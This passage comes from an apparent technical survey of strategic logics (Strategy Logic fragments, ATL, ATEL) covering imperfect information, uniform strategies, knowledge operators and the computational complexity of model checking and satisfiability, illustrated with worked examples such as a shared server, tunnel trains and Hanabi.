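∃x ∃w ∃y ∀z (a,x)(b,y)(H,z) G(¬jam ∧ (a,w)(b,y)(H,z) F served_a).

Here *a* follows x and *b* follows y, jams never occur, and at every point *a* would eventually be served if it switched to the reserve strategy w while *b* kept following y. This is true in idle, because x and y can both be "always wait" and w can be "always request".

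SL[BG], for "Boolean goals", allows goals to be combined with "and", "or" and "not", but an inner goal may not use variables from an outer block. The equilibrium formula fits after some rearrangement. The part about *a* becomes

∃x ∃y ∃z ∀u [ (a,u)(b,y)(H,z) ψ_a → (a,x)(b,y)(H,z) ψ_a ],

and the parts about *b* and H have the same form. The quantifier over u changes from ∃ to ∀ because it moves out of the "if" part of a conditional.

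SL[1G], for "one goal", allows only a single goal after each block of quantifiers. It covers the statement about identical programs, but the equilibrium formula falls outside it, because that formula compares different paths. An example is

∀y ∃x ∀z (b,y)(a,x)(H,z) G(idle → X(served_a ∨ served_b)).

For every strategy of *b*, *a* has a reply that gets one of them served after every visit to idle, whatever H does. This is true because *a* can always do the opposite of *b*. It becomes false if *a* has to choose first, that is, if ∃x comes before ∀y.

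| Logic | After a block of quantifiers | Contains the equilibrium formula? | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL | anything | yes | non-elementary | undecidable |
| SL[NG] | nested goals | yes | non-elementary | undecidable |
| SL[BG] | Boolean combinations of goals | yes | non-elementary | undecidable |
| SL[1G] | one goal | no | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL* | one goal, at most one alternation, no shared strategies | no | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

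Mogavero and colleagues left the cost of model checking SL[BG] open. Bouyer, Gardy and Markey showed in 2015 that it is non-elementary too.

SL[1G] is still more expressive than ATL*. Mogavero and colleagues prove this with the formula ∀x ∃y ∀z (a,x)(b,y)(c,z) X p, in which *b* may respond to *a*'s strategy but must succeed against everything *c* does. They compare two one-step games. In the first, *b* wins by copying *a*'s move. In the second, *a* has an extra move that lets *c* defeat any choice by *b*. The formula is true only in the first game, but no ATL* formula distinguishes the two.

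### Why a single goal keeps the cost down

With one goal, the strategies in a block of quantifiers together determine a single path. What they would do off that path doesn't affect whether the goal holds, so knowing it doesn't help. But a formula like the one about identical histories above compares two paths, and a strategy's choices on one may have to depend on information about the other.

One can therefore decide a one-goal formula move by move, as a game between two players. The ∀-player chooses moves for the ∀ variables and tries to make the goal fail, while the ∃-player chooses moves for the ∃ variables and tries to make it hold. After each history, they pick moves in the order of the quantifiers, the structure goes to the next state, and they repeat this. In the SL[1G] example, the ∀-player picks a move for *b*, the ∃-player picks the opposite move for *a*, and the ∀-player picks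 a move for H, which has no effect in idle. The server then serves one of the agents and returns to idle.

Mogavero and colleagues prove that this game always gives the right answer for SL[1G], so behavioural dependences are enough there. Their algorithm therefore only has to handle choices of moves and avoids the step that caused the repeated exponential growth. The automaton is exponential in the size of the formula, however many alternations the formula has. The remaining steps bring the total to doubly exponential, the same bound as for ATL*.

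### Is there any system that satisfies the formula?

Model checking starts from a given structure, whereas *satisfiability* is the question of whether a formula is true in any structure. A designer might check satisfiability to find out whether a set of requirements is contradictory, but no algorithm can decide it for every SL formula.

Satisfiability is undecidable for SL, partly because SL formulas can require infinitely many moves. Mogavero and colleagues order one agent's strategies by how they fare against the other agent's, and require every strategy to have a greater one. This holds in a game where two agents each name a number, and p is true in the next state if the first number is no larger than the second. It cannot hold in a game with finitely many moves. They then use two such orderings as the axes of an infinite grid and encode the problem of tiling it, which is undecidable.

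They also concluded that satisfiability is much harder than ordinary undecidable problems. Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, found a gap in that part of the proof. The rest of the proof still showed that satisfiability is undecidable, but it left open whether SL has a complete set of axioms, as coalition logic does. First-order coalition logic, which quantifies over single moves instead of whole strategies, does have one. Its model checking needs only polynomial memory, but its satisfiability is still undecidable.

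Pshenitsyn (2026) settled the question in *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic*. Satisfiability for SL is exactly as hard as deciding which statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers are true. This is far harder than the 2017 paper had claimed, and it means that SL has no complete set of axioms that a computer could list. The result holds even for SL[BG] with X as the only temporal operator. In the proof, the states that the game can reach after one move represent numbers. A strategy chooses a second move in each of those states, which acts as a yes or no for each number, so the strategy represents a set of numbers.

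Satisfiability becomes decidable again for SL[1G] and for a fragment that allows only conjunctions of goals and no strategy quantifiers inside temporal operators. Pshenitsyn cites a proof that polynomial memory is enough to decide satisfiability for the second fragment. Satisfiability is also decidable for the whole of SL if the agents take turns, or if the designer fixes in advance how many moves each agent can choose from.

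## What changes when agents cannot see everything?

So far, we have assumed that every agent knows the exact state of the system and its whole history. In practice, an operator may see an alarm without seeing its cause, and a program can read its own variables but not those of other programs. An agent cannot follow a strategy that prescribes different moves in two situations it cannot tell apart.

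### What an agent knows

The standard model of knowledge in computer science is the interpreted system, which Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi set out in their 1995 book *Reasoning About Knowledge*. Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) defines a program's local state as its position in the code and the values of its local variables. A global state combines the local states of all the agents, and a run is the sequence of global states in one possible execution. Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both.

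K_H φ ("H knows φ") is true in a state if φ is true in every reachable state that H cannot distinguish from it. The actual state is one of these, so an agent can only know what is true. There are also three operators for a coalition A:

- E_A φ: every member of A knows φ. (The subscript distinguishes this operator from the path quantifier E.)
- D_A φ: φ is *distributed knowledge*, meaning that the members would know it if they pooled their information.
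- C_A φ: φ is *common knowledge*, meaning that every member knows it, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge give the example of two trains that run on separate tracks but share a narrow tunnel. A controller turns a train's light green only if the other train's light is red, and turns it back to red when the train leaves the tunnel. Each train's local state is "away", "waiting" or "in the tunnel". One requirement is that the eastbound train, whenever it is in the tunnel, knows that the westbound train is not:

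⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(east_in → K_east ¬west_in)

To evaluate it, we collect all reachable states in which the eastbound train is in the tunnel. The lights keep the westbound train out in all of them, so the requirement holds. Mocha, the model checker that van der Hoek and Wooldridge used, had no knowledge operators, so they gave it the equivalent ATL formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(east_in → ¬west_in). When the eastbound train is away, it doesn't know whether the westbound train is in the tunnel, because both possibilities are reachable.

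The goal of a strategy can also be for an agent to learn something, or to be kept from learning it. For example, all the agents together can ensure that the westbound train knows the eastbound train is not in the tunnel, by getting the westbound train into the tunnel. No smaller coalition can guarantee this. A security requirement might be that *a* and *b* can share a message without a third agent *c* learning it. Coercion-resistance in elections similarly concerns what a coercer cannot find out.

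### Abilities that nobody could use

These formulas belong to alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), which van der Hoek and Wooldridge created by adding K, E and C to ATL. They left the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ unchanged, so an agent's strategy in ATEL can still depend on the full state, even if the agent cannot see it.

The problem appears in a variant of the shared server with two kinds of jam, jam_1 and jam_2. We treat the environment as a further agent *e*, which determines the kind of jam that occurs when *a* and *b* both request. H has two keys, each of which clears one kind of jam. Using the wrong key disables the server permanently.

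| State | H plays key 1 | H plays key 2 | H plays none |
|---|---|---|---|
| jam_1 | idle | disabled | jam_1 |
| jam_2 | disabled | idle | jam_2 |

The two jams look the same to H, who can tell all the other states apart. In ATEL, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle is true in both jams, because the strategy "key 1 in jam_1, key 2 in jam_2" always works. K_H ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle is also true, because ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle holds in both states H considers possible. But H still cannot tell which key is right, so adding the knowledge operator has not helped.

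Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge* (2007), use an example with the same structure. A banker sets a safe's code to 0 or 1, and a robber who has not seen the code types a number. The right number opens the safe, and the wrong one locks the robber in the vault. According to ATEL, the robber can open the safe and knows it.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge wrote that agents should reasonably base their choices on what they know, which means making the same choice in states they cannot distinguish. But they thought no ATEL formula could express this condition, and they did not build it into the definition of a strategy. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, report that Jonker and Schobbens both criticised the use of full-information strategies, because the point of modelling observations is that agents lack full information.

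### Uniform strategies

Most later work solves this problem by allowing only uniform strategies, in which an agent makes the same move in all situations it cannot tell apart. Jamroga proposed this for ATEL in 2003. This approach also requires the agent to have the same moves available in all such situations, since otherwise it could tell them apart by looking at its options.

On the server, a uniform strategy for H must prescribe the same move in jam_1 and jam_2, which rules out the strategy that the ATEL answer relied on. Whether H can clear a jam also depends on which states the strategy must work from. Under the *objective* reading, it needs to work only from the actual state, while under the *subjective* reading it must work from every state that the agent considers possible.

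| Reading | What H needs in jam_1 | Is ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle true in jam_1? |
|---|---|---|
| Full sight | a strategy that works from jam_1 | yes: the right key for each jam |
| Objective | a uniform strategy that works from jam_1 | yes: key 1 in both jams |
| Subjective | a uniform strategy that works from both jams | no |

If someone who can see the state, such as an engineer with access to the server's logs, chooses the strategy and H only carries it out, the objective reading is right. If H has to choose the strategy, we need the subjective reading. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) describes subjective ability as being able to "identify and execute" a strategy. An agent that has the ability only when it can see everything might still succeed "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

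Under the subjective reading, H can still guarantee that the server is never disabled by using neither key, although the server may then stay jammed for ever. A better design would give H another move, inspect, that displays the kind of jam. H still could not guarantee idle in the next step, but could guarantee it within two steps by inspecting the server and then using the right key.

An agent can also gain objective ability just by waiting, without learning anything. Before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy for eventually opening the safe, because typing 0 fails if the code is 1 and typing 1 fails if the code is 0. One step later the code is set and one of these strategies would work, so the robber now has a uniform strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes say that he will "magically get one", and advise caution with this notion of ability.

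The model-checking method for ATL, which works backwards from the goal one step at a time, also fails on this example. It would count both states with a set code as winning, and then the state before them, although the robber has no uniform strategy there.

### Knowing that a strategy works and knowing which one

In jam_1, H knows that one of the keys will clear the jam, because this is true in both jams. H doesn't know which key it is. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Following earlier work by Jamroga and van der Hoek, in *Agents that Know How to Play* (2004), Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, which the server can illustrate:

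1. The agent has a uniform strategy that works and knows which one it is. H is in this position after inspecting the server.
2. The agent knows only that some uniform strategy works. H is in this position in either jam, before inspecting.
3. Some uniform strategy works, but the agent may not know that there is one. Suppose there were a third kind of jam that looked the same and that neither key could clear. In jam_1, key 1 would still work, but H could no longer be sure that any key would.
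4. Some behaviour would succeed, but there may be no uniform strategy that describes it. From idle, H would clear every jam at the first attempt by always happening to pick the right key.

Each level implies the ones after it. ATEL can express only level 4. With uniform strategies and the objective reading, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle expresses level 3 and K_H ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle expresses level 2, but they still cannot express level 1. The order of the quantifiers is wrong, because K_H ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle says that some strategy works for each state H considers possible, and the strategy may differ from state to state, whereas knowing how to clear the jam requires one strategy that works for all of those states.

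Schobbens's 2004 solution was to build the subjective reading into ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Jamroga and van der Hoek instead added labels to the operator to specify who must identify the strategy and which kind of group knowledge this requires. Jamroga and Ågotnes found this expressive but "rather baroque", and introduced an operator for *constructive knowledge*, 𝕂. The name comes from mathematical constructivism, which holds that proving an object exists requires producing it. Their logic evaluates formulas in sets of states as well as in single states. To evaluate 𝕂_H ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle in jam_1, we take the set {jam_1, jam_2} and look for one strategy that works from both states. There is none, so the formula is false, while K_H ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle is true.

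### Who has to find the plan?

There are more possibilities for a coalition. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a game in which two robots, R and S, each receive one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen, and see only their own card. They win together if R ends up with a better card than S. An ace beats the other two cards, and a king beats a queen. R may swap its card for the one left in the deck and, at the same moment, S may change the rules so that a queen beats an ace.

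For every deal, R and S have a pair of moves that wins, so in ATEL it is common knowledge that they can win. But no pair of uniform strategies wins for every deal, because if R holds the queen, R must swap it when S has the king and keep it when S has the ace.

Once the robots have their cards, what they can do depends on who has to recognise the plan:

- If R has the ace and S the queen, the plan "R keeps its card and S leaves the rules alone" wins, and both can see this. R knows that an ace beats whatever S holds, and S knows that R's card beats a queen. The plan is not common knowledge. S thinks that R may have the king, and an R with the king would think that S may have the ace, in which case the plan loses.
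- If R has the queen and S the ace, R cannot tell whether to swap. S can work out a joint plan that is sure to win: R swaps a king but keeps a queen, and S changes the rules. If S can send this plan to R before they move, they win.

Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single notion of collective knowledge suits every case. Distributed knowledge of a winning plan is enough if the coalition's members can talk first, but they need something like common knowledge if they have to coordinate without communicating. The planner may also be outside the coalition, as when a company hires consultants to find a strategy that its own staff will carry out. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) defines a version of ATL* for the case without communication, alongside the objective and subjective versions.

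### Four kinds of agent

An agent's memory also affects which situations it can tell apart. Schobbens treated information and memory as separate choices, which gives four variants of ATL. In his notation, I and i stand for perfect and imperfect information, and R and r for perfect recall and no recall beyond the current state.

To see the difference, suppose the server displays an error code identifying the kind of jam for one step before each jam, and the display then goes blank. The table gives the truth value in idle of the ATL* formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(jam → X idle), where "jam" means either kind. The formula is true if H can clear every jam at the first attempt. H can recognise idle, so the objective and subjective readings agree there.

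| Variant | H's move may depend on | Without error code | With error code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR | the full history of states | true | true |
| Ir | the current state | true | true |
| iR | the history of what H has seen | false | true |
| ir | what H sees now | false | false |

With perfect recall, a uniform strategy only has to make the same move after *histories* that look the same to the agent. The error code makes the histories before the two jams look different, so H can use the right key if H remembers the code. Without memory, H has only the current display to go on, and it is blank in both cases.

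*Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) compares which formulas are true in all models under each variant. In ATL, the variants IR and Ir give the same set, since memory makes no difference to an agent who sees everything. Most of the other variants differ from one another, so changing what agents see or remember usually changes the general laws of ability too. For example, most algorithms rely on a law that reduces a lasting or eventual ability to a series of one-step abilities, and this law fails in some variants. For iR, no algorithm can decide model checking in general, as Dima and Tiplea (2011) proved in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

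### Knowing what the others will do

H could identify a jam by knowing *e*'s strategy instead of by observing the server. For example, if H knew that *e* always produces jam_1, H could safely use key 1. Most strategic logics assume either that agents know only their own strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) developed a model that covers the cases in between.

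The model records who knows whose strategy as a list of sequences of agents. The sequence H, *e* means that H knows *e*'s strategy, and *a*, H, *e* means that *a* knows that H knows it. An agent considers a history possible only if it fits both the agent's observations and the strategies the agent knows.

They apply this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to build stacks in ascending order. Suppose Ann sees that Bea has a 1 and that Cal, who plays after Bea, has a 2. Telling Cal about the 2 and letting Bea infer that she has a 1 is better than telling Bea directly, because one hint then gets two cards played. Sierra Miranda and Studer give Ann the strategy of hinting to Cal if Bea has a 1 and otherwise telling Bea that she has none. If Bea knows this strategy, she can infer from the hint to Cal that she has a 1. If she doesn't,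 she can't rule out that Ann would have given Cal the hint even if Bea had no 1. Ann can therefore rely on the hint only if she knows that Bea knows her strategy.

In other cases, no finite number of levels is enough. Two agents have the inputs 0 and 1, and both know this. They must agree on one of the two values, which means that the choice must become common knowledge. One agent picks the smaller value and doesn't announce it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if that agent's strategy is common knowledge. The proof depends on the agent not announcing the value, since a public announcement could make the value common knowledge without anyone knowing the strategy behind it.

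They also prove that model checking is decidable for formulas without the common-knowledge operator. A formula with k nested knowledge operators depends only on sequences of at most k + 2 agents, so a program needs to consider only finitely many sequences. They leave decidability open for formulas with common knowledge, where sequences of every length can matter. Their language has no quantifiers over strategies, so it can express what agents know while everyone follows given strategies, but not what a coalition could guarantee by choosing new ones.

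### Imperfect information as a comparison of paths

Strategy logic does have such quantifiers. One extension, SL_ii, adds imperfect information by labelling each quantifier with the observations its strategy can depend on. If o stands for H's view of the server, ∃z^o means "there is a strategy z that gives the same move after any two histories that look the same under o".

*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) connects imperfect information to *hyperproperties*, a topic from computer security. A hyperproperty is a property that compares several paths. For example, to check that a program doesn't leak a password, one compares two runs with different passwords and requires that an outsider see the same thing in both. Beutner and Finkbeiner's logic HyperSL extends strategy logic with names for paths, so that one temporal formula can refer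 to several paths at once. Although all strategies in HyperSL have full information, they prove that it is as expressive as SL_ii, provided that no strategy quantifiers occur inside temporal operators. The proof translates model-checking problems in each direction.

The translation from SL_ii to HyperSL replaces ∃z^o with "there is a strategy z, and z is uniform". Uniformity is a hyperproperty because it compares paths. If two paths on which H follows z have looked the same to H so far, H must make the same next move on both. Comparing a path through jam_1 with a path through jam_2 would reveal a strategy that uses a different key in each. To express this comparison in a formula, Beutner and Finkbeiner first modify the model so that each state has a unique label and records the moves that led to it.

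To translate in the other direction, Beutner and Finkbeiner run several copies of the system at once, one for each path in the formula, and use imperfect information to ensure that each strategy depends only on its own copy. This makes the model larger. The server with two jams has six states, so comparing two paths takes 36 states and comparing three takes 216. Model checking is undecidable for both logics, so neither translation yields a general algorithm. But a restricted class of formulas that is decidable in one logic might lead to a decidable class in the other, and Beutner and Finkbeiner suggest trying existing tools for imperfect information on translated HyperSL problems.

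## How much computation does checking these statements take?

The cost of model checking depends on the logic, on what the agents can see and remember, and on how the modeller writes down the model. Computer scientists compare such problems by complexity class, which describes how fast the required time or memory grows with the length of the input. The classes refer to the worst case, that is, to the hardest inputs of each length. These are the ones that matter here:

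- P: the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its square.
- NP: every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, although finding it may take much longer. For a sudoku, the certificate is the completed grid.
- P^NP: polynomial time for a program that can also get instant answers to NP questions. Many papers call this class Δ2P.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory, with no limit on time.
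- EXP and NEXP: the counterparts of P and NP with exponential time.
- P^NEXP: polynomial time plus instant answers to NEXP questions.
- AEXP(poly): exponential time for a procedure that makes "there is" choices and "for every" choices, and switches between the two at most polynomially often.
- 2EXPTIME: doubly exponential time.

Each class contains all those above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. An EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers expect the same of problems complete for NP, P^NP or PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

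In the table, an explicit model lists every state and transition, while a succinct model consists of rules over variables. Alur et al. proved the explicit-model results for ATL and ATL* with full sight, and He et al. proved or collected those for agents without memory.

| Logic | Agents see | Memory | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic | everything | irrelevant | P | PSPACE-complete |
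| ATL | everything | irrelevant | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| ATL* | everything | perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic | everything | perfect recall | non-elementary | non-elementary |
| Coalition logic, subjective | part | none | between NP and P^NP | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL | part | none | P^NP-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL* | part | none | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
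| Strategy logic with knowledge | part | none | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |
| ATL, ATL*, strategy logic | part | perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

### Why ATL is cheap and ATL* is not

For a structure with m transitions and an ATL formula of length l, model checking takes time proportional to m × l. Alur and colleagues get this bound by splitting each step into two turns, in which the coalition picks a joint move and then the other agents reply. For each joint move, a program can count the replies that do not yet lead into the set of winning states. Whenever a state joins the set, the program lowers the count for each transition into that state. When a count reaches zero, the coalition can guarantee reaching the set by playing that move. Each transition lowers a count at most once, so the work for one temporal operator is proportional to m.

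One example is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F served_a on the shared server. In idle, *a*'s move "request" has two possible replies, one leading to served_a and the other to jam. The state served_a is in the set from the start, so the count drops from two to one. The count stays at one because jam never joins the set, and the formula is false in idle.

Fairness assumptions make model checking harder. It becomes PSPACE-complete when they have the strong form used in the train-crossing example, where a controller that keeps receiving requests must keep granting some. With w such assumptions, model checking takes at most m^O(w) × l time, which is still polynomial for any fixed w.

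Counting replies is not enough for an ATL* goal such as GF served_a ∧ GF served_b, because no single visit to a state achieves the goal. The algorithm first turns the temporal formula into an automaton that accepts the paths on which the formula holds. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and it may need to guess how a path will continue. A strategy cannot rely on such guesses because the other agents have not yet moved, so the algorithm needs a deterministic automaton. Removing the guesses can make the automaton exponentially larger again. The algorithm then combines the deterministic automaton with the structure and looks for a winning strategy.

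No algorithm can avoid the double exponential in general, because ATL* model checking includes Church's program synthesis problem. In a structure where the environment and the system take turns setting the values of all the propositions, with no other restrictions, ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ is true exactly if some program meets the specification ψ against every environment. This problem was already known to be 2EXPTIME-hard, even with a fixed number of propositions. The structure can stay the same size while the formula grows, so the second exponential comes entirely from the formula. For formulas of bounded length, ATL* model checking takes polynomial time in the size of the structure.

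ATL* is also easier to check when agents have no memory, because they then have only finitely many strategies. A program can try these one at a time, reusing the same storage space for each.

### Why partial sight breaks the method

The fixpoint method fails under imperfect information, as in the example of the robber and the safe, because it evaluates each state separately and does not track which states need the same move. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) notes that this also makes it awkward to build strategies step by step.

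For memoryless agents, the alternative is to guess a uniform strategy, delete the moves it rules out and check what remains with the CTL algorithm. The strategy is a short certificate, with one move for each observation the agent might make, so checking a formula with a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is in NP. With nested formulas and negations, the program also has to determine when no strategy exists, which raises the complexity from NP to P^NP. *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ2P-complete*, a report by Jamroga and Dix, shows that the problem is complete for this class, also written Δ2P.

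A small game shows why guessing is hard to avoid. It uses a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false". Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every condition in such a list is a standard NP-complete problem. In the game, an opponent picks a condition and the agent names a variable in it. The agent then sees only that variable and must choose "true" or "false". It wins if its choice satisfies the condition. A memoryless agent gives x the same value whichever condition the opponent picked, so it has a winning strategy exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole list. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion assignments.

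An agent with memory wins this game easily because it can remember the condition and choose accordingly. Memory sometimes makes it easier to check what a lone agent can guarantee, but it can make the same question undecidable for a coalition.

### How two agents can be made to run a computer

Alur and colleagues stated in 2002 that ATL model checking is undecidable for coalitions with imperfect information and perfect recall, relying on a personal communication from Yannakakis. Dima and Tiplea published the first proof for ATL in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

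Their proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell, rewrites it and moves one cell left or right. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. Dima and Tiplea convert each machine into a structure where ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could model-check all such formulas would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

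The structure is finite and cannot hold an unlimited tape, so the possible histories serve as the tape instead. At the start, agent 3, the opponent, alternates between two special states any number of times and then leaves. Agent 1 notices only visits to one of these states, and agent 2 notices only visits to the other. The point at which agent 3 leaves determines which piece of tape the history represents.

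| Piece of tape | Signals seen by agent 1 | Signals seen by agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| left border | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| separator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| separator 2 | 2 | 2 |

Any two neighbouring pieces look the same to one of the agents. The joint strategy must avoid the error state in every possible history, not only the one that happens, so it has to handle the entire tape correctly.

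Suppose the head is on cell 1 and the machine's next instruction moves it to the right:

1. In the history for cell 1, agent 1 has to announce the instruction, because any other move leads to the error state.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this history from the one for separator 1, so it makes the same announcement there, and the separator's state records the instruction.
3. In the next step, agent 2 has to announce the recorded instruction in separator 1. It must then do the same in cell 2, which looks identical to it, and this puts the head on cell 2.

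For a move to the left, the agents swap roles. Two steps of the game therefore simulate one step of the machine. If the machine halts, agents 1 and 2 have no valid instruction to announce, and they cannot avoid the error state in every history.

The strategies are simple, since each agent only has to simulate the machine and count its own signals. Dima and Tiplea conclude that the difficulty comes from how the two agents' views overlap.

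### Which cases remain decidable

A lone agent cannot create this chain of overlapping views. It only needs to remember which states are still possible given what it has seen. A structure with n states has fewer than 2^n such sets, so a program can treat each set as one state of a larger game with perfect information. Alur and colleagues proved that ATL model checking is EXP-complete for turn-based structures in which every coalition has just one member. Tracking sets of possible states also works for a coalition whose members all have the same information, which in practice means that they have identical sensors or can share everything they observe before each move over a channel that never fails.

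_Decidability results for ATL* with imperfect information and perfect recall_ (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that model checking also remains decidable when the members' information differs, provided the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below it. This would hold on the server if H saw everything *a* sees and *a* saw everything *b* sees. It fails if *a* and *b* each have a private variable that the other cannot read, and it fails for agents 1 and 2 in the Turing machine construction. The result also covers rankings that depend on what agents have learned so far, and even rankings that change during play. Model checking is non-elementary even with a fixed ranking.

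They prove a similar result for ATL* with strategy contexts. The ranking has to match the order of the quantifiers, so that agents in an inner quantifier see at least as much as agents in an outer one. The result therefore covers formulas that first fix the strategy of a poorly informed program and then state what a better-informed supervisor can do, but not necessarily formulas that use the reverse order.

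Another line of research covers only systems where all actions are public. Agents may start with private information, as card players do, but everyone sees every later move. This fits an open auction, or a system that writes each command to a log that all agents read, but not agents that can send each other private messages. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) contrasts this search for decidable classes with its own approach, which keeps the general problem and analyses the shape of the structure with an ordinary branching-time model checker. Such a procedure can be useful, but if it always stops and never gives a wrong answer, it must leave some cases unanswered.

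The simplest restriction is to limit memory. If agents have no memory, there are finitely many strategies to try, and bounded memory reduces to this case if the modeller includes the memory's contents in the state. Real programs do have finite memory, but the modeller must choose the limit in advance, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible memory contents. A strategy found within the limit is still a real guarantee, since an agent with more memory can follow it too, but a negative result rules out only strategies within the limit. If the question is whether *a* and *b* can together evade a monitor, a negative result for memoryless strategies is weak evidence that they can't.

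### When the model is too big to write down

In practice, the size of the model is often the main obstacle, even for ATL with full sight. One shared server has 4 states and 8 transitions. If n copies run at the same time, each with its own *a*, *b* and H, the combined system has 4^n states and 8^n transitions, because every state of one server can occur with every state of the others.

| Servers | Yes-or-no variables needed | States | Transitions |
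|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 512 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 20 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.2 × 10^18 |

At a billion transitions per second, a single pass over the system with 20 servers would take more than 36 years. This is the *state explosion* problem. If the servers were independent, checking a single copy would be enough. But if one operator watches all 20 and can reset only one at a time, a jam on one server affects how long the others must wait, so the servers have to be checked together.

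A model can also be very large because it has many transitions, even if it has few states. Suppose a single server has 30 clients, serves a client that requests alone, and jams if several request at once. The model has only 32 states: idle, jam and one for each client being served. But the idle state has 2^30 transitions, one for each combination of the clients' moves. Jamroga and Dix, in *Model Checking Abilities of Agents*, point out that ATL models usually grow exponentially as agents are added. Even an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the model therefore tends to slow down exponentially with each further agent.

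A modeller could describe this server's transitions with a few rules instead of a table. In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby study models of this kind, which still list the states. Working back even one step from the goal then means searching for a joint move that works against every combination of replies. They show that ATL model checking for these models is complete for Δ3P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given instant answers to questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, ...?"

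The states can be left implicit too. According to He and colleagues, the earlier account of this case is a 2006 paper by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge. It considers agents with full sight and models written in the Simple Reactive Modules Language, a compact notation based on the input language of the model checker Mocha. Model checking is then EXP-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for coalition logic. Expanding such a model into an explicit one and running the linear algorithm on it takes exponential time, and the ATL result means that no method can do fundamentally better on every input. Coalition logic is easier because each of its operators concerns only the next step.

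For memoryless agents with partial sight, He and colleagues determined the complexity themselves. In a succinct model, even one strategy can be exponentially large. An agent that sees 20 yes-or-no variables may face 1,048,576 different observations, and its strategy needs a move for each. Guessing such a strategy is a NEXP task. Nested formulas also require the program to establish that some strategies do not exist, so the complexity for ATL and ATL* rises to P^NEXP. ATL* is no harder than ATL here because handling the temporal formula takes exponential work, which is no worse than expanding the model. In strategy logic, a formula can alternate between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", so the complexity is AEXP(poly).

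Complexity also depends on how ability is read. Under the objective reading, coalition logic with partial sight stays in PSPACE, because only the moves in the actual state count. Under the subjective reading, the joint strategy must also work from the other states that members consider possible. States that one member cannot tell apart may look different to another, who then needs a table of moves for a single step. This makes coalition logic P^NEXP-complete.

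These results replace a 2015 claim by Huang, Chen and Su that the problem is NEXP-complete for ATL and ATL*. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the proof. The argument for NEXP-hardness used a formula with a single X, which needs only PSPACE under the objective reading. The argument for membership in NEXP used a procedure that switches many times between "there is" and "for every", which places the problem in AEXP(poly) and not in NEXP. Other results in this area have also needed correction. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby corrected earlier algorithms that mishandled negation, and an erratum to Bulling, Dix and Jamroga's survey *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* marks two of its theorems as incorrect.

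### What the classes predict about running times

If the relevant complexity classes differ, a completeness result rules out a method that is fast on every input. It does not predict how long checking a particular model will take. Jamroga complains in *Easy Yet Hard* that changing the context can produce different complexity results for the same problem, and that these results are often far from the complexity people meet in practice.

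For example, model checking for ATL with full sight is linear if we measure the input by its transitions, Δ3P-complete if we measure it by states and agents, and EXP-complete if we measure it by the symbols in a set of rules. All three results are correct, and checking the 20 servers takes the same time whichever one we quote, because the results differ only in the measure of size they compare that time with.

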